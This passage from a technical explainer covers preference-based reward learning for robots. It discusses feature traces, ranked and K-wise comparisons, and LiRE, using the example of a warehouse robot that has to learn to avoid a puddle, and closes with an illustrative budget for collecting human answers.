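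Their theorem bounds the suboptimality gap by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as people answer more comparisons. The second depends on the size and coverage of the recordings, so such a method can't reduce it, however many answers people give.

### The cost of visiting a dangerous region

Exploration is dangerous when the agent can damage itself or others. A real robot that covered the warehouse floor evenly at half a metre per second would drive through the puddle about six times an hour, and the first trip could destroy its motors. Optimistic planning increases this risk if estimates for the puddle are uncertain, because the bonus for uncertainty steers the robot towards it.

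Asking people about imagined behaviour avoids the damage that exploration can cause. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2020) show people states that the agent has not visited. A person can reject a wet route, for example, before any robot takes it. Constructed questions are therefore preferable to exploration whenever the hazard is known and someone can depict it accurately.

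Exploration in a simulator is also safe, but the comparisons are only as good as the simulator's model of the hazard. If the simulated robot drives through water without any visible effect, a person who doesn't know that water can damage the motors may judge the wet route to be fine.

### Regions nobody has thought of

A planner who knows about puddles can construct a wet position without searching. Otherwise, she has to search for puddles. Augmentation searches near existing examples, Info-Synth near the estimated ideal, and planning by uncertainty wherever the ensembles disagree.

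Picking starting states far from earlier ones depends less on the model, but the number of regions to cover grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Cutting each of six ranges in half gives 64 cells, more than the 40 starting states in El Hasnaouy and colleagues' experiment. Distance also weights all coordinates equally, so most of the questions may be about differences that don't matter.

It therefore makes sense to keep some purely random questions, as Bobu and colleagues do. A thousand random comparisons have at least a 95% chance of including a state from a given region if the region's probability is at least 0.0015. The puddle is slightly below that threshold, and the dangerous stretch of ramp is far below it.

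All of these searches can only find states the simulator can produce. If the simulated floor is always dry, random draws, optimisation and exploration will never produce a wet position, and the data will contain none until a real robot drives into a puddle.

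## Collecting many comparisons inside one region

If the robot has to cross the puddle, the planner needs to know which parts of it are worst. Random sampling needs about three million questions for a 95% chance of comparing two positions inside the puddle. Constructed questions can compare two such positions from the start, but each answer orders only those two. A person can order many positions in one movement by driving a simulated robot slowly from the deepest water to the edge while the simulator records each position.

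### Feature traces

A recording of this kind is a *feature trace*, a sequence of states along which one feature steadily decreases. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced traces to teach a robot a feature its designers had left out. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to rewards in which a person teaches every feature. In its main example, the person places a robot arm holding a mug directly above a laptop, then moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance.

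The method assumes that each state in a trace has at least as much of the feature as every later state. A trace of m states therefore gives m(m − 1)/2 ordered pairs, so a 20-state trace gives 190 pairs and ten such traces give 1,900. The traces in the 2022 paper averaged 31 states, and a trace of that length gives 465 pairs.

For the puddle, the feature is the depth of the water under the wheels. The puddle's radius is 18 cm, so a trace with one position per centimetre can contain 19 wet positions and end on a dry one. These 20 positions form 190 pairs, of which 171 are inside comparisons and 19 are mixed. The pairs compare depth, however, and don't yet measure reward.

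The trace should stop at the first dry position. Depth is zero everywhere on dry floor, so if the person kept driving, the method would wrongly rank the nearer dry positions above the farther ones. Features that change abruptly cause the same problem. If the feature recorded only whether the wheels were wet, 171 of the 190 pairs the method ranks would actually be ties. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that people may find discontinuous features cumbersome to teach.

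### Linking the traces

No ordered pair compares states from different traces. If one trace leaves the puddle to the north and another to the south, a network could assign values that fall from 10 to 8 along the first and from 3 to 0 along the second. It would order every pair correctly, even though it gives values of 10 and 3 to starting points in the same deep water.

To prevent this, the method assumes that every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest. It pairs the first state of each trace with the first state of every other trace, does the same for the last states, and treats each pair as a tie. Ten traces have 45 pairs of starts and 45 pairs of ends, which brings the total to 1,990. If a trace has to start in water half as deep, the person can give it a starting value of 50%.

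A neural network then learns a value φ(s) for each state. P(s above s′), the chance that state s ranks above state s′, follows the Bradley-Terry model with φ in place of the reward. The loss adds a term for the links to the usual cross-entropy:

loss = −(sum over ordered pairs of ln P(s above s′)) − λ · (sum over links of ln P(s above s′) + ln P(s′ above s))

The constant λ sets the weight of the links. An ordered pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the first state's value is 1 higher than the second's, and 0.05 if it is 3 higher. A link adds 1.39, its minimum, when the two values are equal, and 2.25 when they differ by 2.

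Ordered pairs far outnumber links, and in the first version of the method this could leave the traces with quite different starting values. Bobu and colleagues therefore put five copies of each link in the data and multiplied the loss on each copy by ten. The 90 links then have about as much weight as 4,500 ordered pairs.

In a clean trace no pair contradicts another, so the loss keeps falling as the gaps between values widen. The scale of φ is therefore arbitrary, and the algorithm rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The spacing of the intermediate values depends on the network and the loss. A trace shows that the middle of the puddle is worse than the rim, but not how much worse.

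### From a feature to a reward

The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the new feature starts with a weight of zero. Traces cannot determine its weight, or even whether deep water is good or bad.

In the online version of the method, the weight comes from a correction. The person pushes the robot off its planned path, and the algorithm updates the penalty weight:

new weight = old weight + α · (feature total on the planned path − feature total on the corrected path)

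If the planned path has a total depth value of 8, the corrected path has 2, and the step size α is 0.1, the weight rises from 0 to 0.6. The robot then plans a new path. Bobu and colleagues note that comparisons could set the weight instead. Fewer comparisons would then be needed, because every mixed comparison would help to estimate this one weight instead of the separate rewards of many wet positions.

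A correction can also reveal that a feature is missing. The robot compares the person's push with the most efficient push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the person's push was much less efficient, they were probably correcting something the known features leave out, so the robot asks for traces. This works only if someone sees the mistake and intervenes.

### Experiments with traces

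Bobu and colleagues used a real robot arm to test six features, including the arm's height above a table, the tilt of a coffee cup and the horizontal distance from a laptop. An expert recorded 20 traces per feature, or 40 for the two hardest. They trained networks on random subsets of these traces, then compared each learned feature with its true formula on 10,000 states drawn uniformly from everywhere the arm could reach.

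The height and laptop features performed well with just four traces. The hardest feature had high values above either of two objects and somewhat lower values between them. With ten traces, the network learned this feature's general shape but missed the finer structure. It recovered that structure when it received only the nine relevant coordinates instead of 27, so thousands of ordered pairs did not make up for irrelevant inputs.

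Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features in a simulator, giving ten traces per feature by dragging the arm with a mouse. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to an untrained network's. The difference from the expert was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but with only 12 people this is weak evidence that the features were equally good. Several participants said they knew which trace they wanted to give but had trouble producing it with a mouse.

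To test whether better features lead to better rewards, Bobu and colleagues compared their method with a neural network that learned the reward directly from demonstrations of the task. They gave the network more data, with 61 to 64 states per demonstration versus 31 per trace.

When the robot lacked only one feature, the rewards learned with traces were closer to the true reward than the baseline's at every amount of data. Paths planned with them were also better over 100 start-goal pairs. The rewards were still more accurate when the traces came from the 12 novices in the simulator and the baseline's demonstrations came from an expert with the real arm.

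The results were weaker when a person had to teach every feature. With an expert's traces, the method was more accurate overall, although the baseline caught up on a task with one simple feature. With the novices' traces, the method had no significant advantage over the baseline. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to combining several noisy features, and suggest that novices would do better with a real arm.

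None of these experiments included a reward model trained on comparisons. They show that ten traces can be a better use of data than ten demonstrations, but not how many random or actively selected comparisons ten traces replace. They also matched the methods by the number of recorded states, not by the human time they required.

### Ranking several items

Ranking several items in one answer also produces many ordered pairs. The usual model for this is Plackett-Luce, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best item, then the best of the remaining items, and so on. For three items,

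P(A, then B, then C) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B) + exp R(C)) × exp R(B) / (exp R(B) + exp R(C))

If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, this is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. With two items, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Theorists call such answers K-wise comparisons, where K is the number of items. An algorithm can fit the whole ranking with this formula or split it into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fit them as ordinary comparisons. Under Plackett-Luce, each pair on its own has the correct Bradley-Terry probability, but the second method wrongly treats the pairs as independent. A ranking can never contain a cycle (A above B, B above C and C above A, or the reverse), while three independent comparisons of A, B and C would form one 13% of the time.

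The Fisher information shows how far the pair count exaggerates the evidence. For K items that are about equally good, one Plackett-Luce ranking is worth

2 · (K − 1 − 1/2 − 1/3 − … − 1/K)

independent comparisons spread evenly over the pairs.

| Items ranked | Ordered pairs | Equivalent independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 190 | 33 |

A ranking of five items saves time only if the person can produce it faster than five or six separate answers.

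Theoretical and experimental results differ on whether to split a ranking into pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) summarises the theory. Zhu and colleagues prove that fitting the whole ranking is more efficient as the data set grows. Lee, Yi and Oh show that longer rankings can help more if their items are informative, but they also report that splitting worked better in experiments and took less computation.

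Katkuri and colleagues tested both approaches on three simulated robot-arm tasks, running each method five times. In each of 182 rounds, a vision-language model answered four questions about images sampled uniformly from the replay buffer.

| Type of answer | Pairs per answer | Opening a drawer | Closing a door | Pressing a button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single comparison | 1 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
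| Ranking of five, fitted whole | 10 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Ranking of five, split into pairs | 10 | 89% | 47% | 7% |

Collecting ten times as many pairs did not consistently improve the success rate. No difference between whole and split rankings was significant after correction for multiple tests. Success rates varied widely between runs, with standard errors of up to 22 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Ranking five similar images may also have been harder for the model than ranking two.

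### Building a ranking from ordinary answers

People find it hard to produce a long ranking in one go. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, build rankings from pairwise comparisons. Their method, LiRE, keeps a ranked list of segments, with equally good ones grouped together. The person compares each new segment with one from the middle of the list, then with one from the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on until its place is found. If the person declares a tie, the new segment joins the group it was compared with. Placing a segment among 15 groups takes at most four answers.

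Each list built from 100 answers contained about 47 segments and gave about 1,100 pairs, or about 11 per answer. An earlier method, SeqRank, compares each new segment with one collected before it. It gave only 2.2 pairs per answer because its ranked lists had two or three levels.

The disadvantage of ranked lists is that the person sees fewer different segments, which makes a small region harder to find by random sampling. In the warehouse, 500 independent comparisons contain 1,000 random positions and have a 63% chance of including at least one in the puddle. Five ranked lists, each built from 100 answers, contain about 237 positions in total, and the chance drops to 21%. Ranked lists become useful once the planner can fill them with positions from inside the region.

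Choi and colleagues tested LiRE on simulated robot-arm tasks with 500 simulated answers and a fixed set of recordings. They also replaced exp R in the Bradley-Terry formula with R, restricted to positive values, which spreads out the rewards of the best behaviour. The table shows the separate effects of the two changes on three of the tasks.

| Comparisons | Formula | Closing a box | Turning a dial | Pulling a lever |
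|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Exponential | 10% | 50% | 51% |
| Ranked lists | Exponential | 23% | 66% | 58% |
| Independent | Linear | 11% | 77% | 70% |
| Ranked lists | Linear | 52% | 79% | 96% |

Lists helped with either formula, but much of the total gain on the dial and lever tasks came from the linear formula. On the sweeping task, LiRE did no better than independent comparisons with the exponential formula.

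Longer lists were generally better, even though they used fewer segments in total. With 500 answers and the linear formula, the lever-pulling success rate was 70% for independent comparisons, 96% for five lists of 100 answers, and 99% for a single list. The recordings came from the replay buffers of learning agents, and the tests measured ordinary task success, which did not depend on finding a hazard as rare as the puddle. Choi and colleagues also tried fitting whole rankings with Plackett-Luce, but splitting the rankings into pairs did better in most cases.

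One of the researchers also gave 200 real answers for each method on a button-pressing task. With the linear formula, the success rate was 91% for LiRE, 74% for SeqRank and 43% for independent comparisons. The difference is large, but it comes from one person who knew the method.

Binary search requires consistent preferences, because a wrong first answer can send a segment to the wrong half of the list. If the best of 47 segments ends up in the lower half, at least 23 pairs are wrong. LiRE still lost less performance than independent comparisons when up to 30% of the simulated answers were wrong, but those errors were random, and a real person's may not be. The answers within a list also have to come one after another, so several raters can't work on it at once.

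### How much a trace is worth

Comparisons between the 19 pairs of neighbouring states in a 20-state trace imply the other 171 comparisons. If a person ranked 20 states from unrelated situations, her ranking would be equivalent to about 33 independent comparisons, according to the table above. A trace is probably less informative, because its states come from a single path and differ little except in position. Bobu and colleagues point out that recording the same trace ten times is no better than recording it once.

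Traces that all leave the puddle to the south create another problem. The robot moves away from the north wall as the water gets shallower, so a network could learn nearness to the north wall instead of the intended feature. Traces that leave in different directions break this correlation. To test whether the network has learned the wrong feature, the planner should hold out whole traces, because holding out random pairs would put nearly identical states from one path in both the training set and the test set.

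A single mistake in a trace can make many pairs wrong, rather than just one as in an ordinary comparison. Suppose the person starts recording one position too early, while the robot is still on dry floor. That position then ranks above 19 others, and most or all of those pairs are wrong. It is also linked to the nine other starting positions, and with the extra weighting those links count as much as about 450 ordered pairs. If the person drives the robot in at one edge, through the centre and out at the other side, the trace contains as many wrong pairs as correct ones.

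The person may also be unable to see that the feature is not decreasing steadily along the trace. For example, a puddle with two deep spots has a shallow ridge between them, and a trace that crosses the ridge goes from deep to shallow to deep again. Small errors are less serious because the correct pairs outnumber the incorrect ones. The expert's traces met the assumptions only approximately, and the networks still learned good features.

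The largest limitation is that somebody has to know which features to teach. Bobu and colleagues told their participants which ones to teach, and did not test whether people can teach a feature they care about but have never put into words. They mention comfort as an example of a feature so abstract that a person might not know how to demonstrate it.

### An example budget for the puddle

The following budget is illustrative and untested. It assumes that an answer takes four seconds and a trace 30 seconds, and that ramming a shelf is about as bad as driving through the deepest water. It also assumes that the active learner picks 100 mixed comparisons from a pool of 100,000 independently drawn pairs, about 200 of which are mixed. The number it actually picks could be anywhere from zero to 200.

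| Part of the budget | Human time | Expected mixed comparisons | Expected inside comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 traces of 20 positions | 5 minutes | 190, of depth only | 1,710, of depth only |
| 600 random comparisons | 40 minutes | 1.2 | 0.0006 |
| 300 actively selected comparisons | 20 minutes | 100 | At most 0.1 |
| 16 constructed comparisons of deep water with ramming a shelf | 1 minute | 16 | 0 |
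| For comparison: 990 random comparisons and nothing else | 66 minutes | 2 | 0.001 |

The traces should come first because the active learner may miss mixed comparisons until it has a feature for depth. The 1,900 pairs from the traces provide at most as much information as 330 independent comparisons, but random sampling would almost certainly produce no comparisons inside the region in the same time.

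The random comparisons are meant to cover ordinary preferences and unlisted hazards. Six hundred of them have at least a 95% chance of including a position from any given region whose probability is 0.0025 or more.

The 16 constructed comparisons measure the size of the penalty. If all 100 selected mixed comparisons were between the deepest water and dry floor, the answers would be so predictable that the estimated penalty would still have a standard error of about 2 units. Once the penalty for ramming a shelf is known, 16 comparisons against it reduce the standard error to about 0.5. The depth feature then extends the estimate to the rest of the puddle, although it takes a few constructed comparisons in shallow water to check that the penalty grows with the learned feature, as it does in the model.
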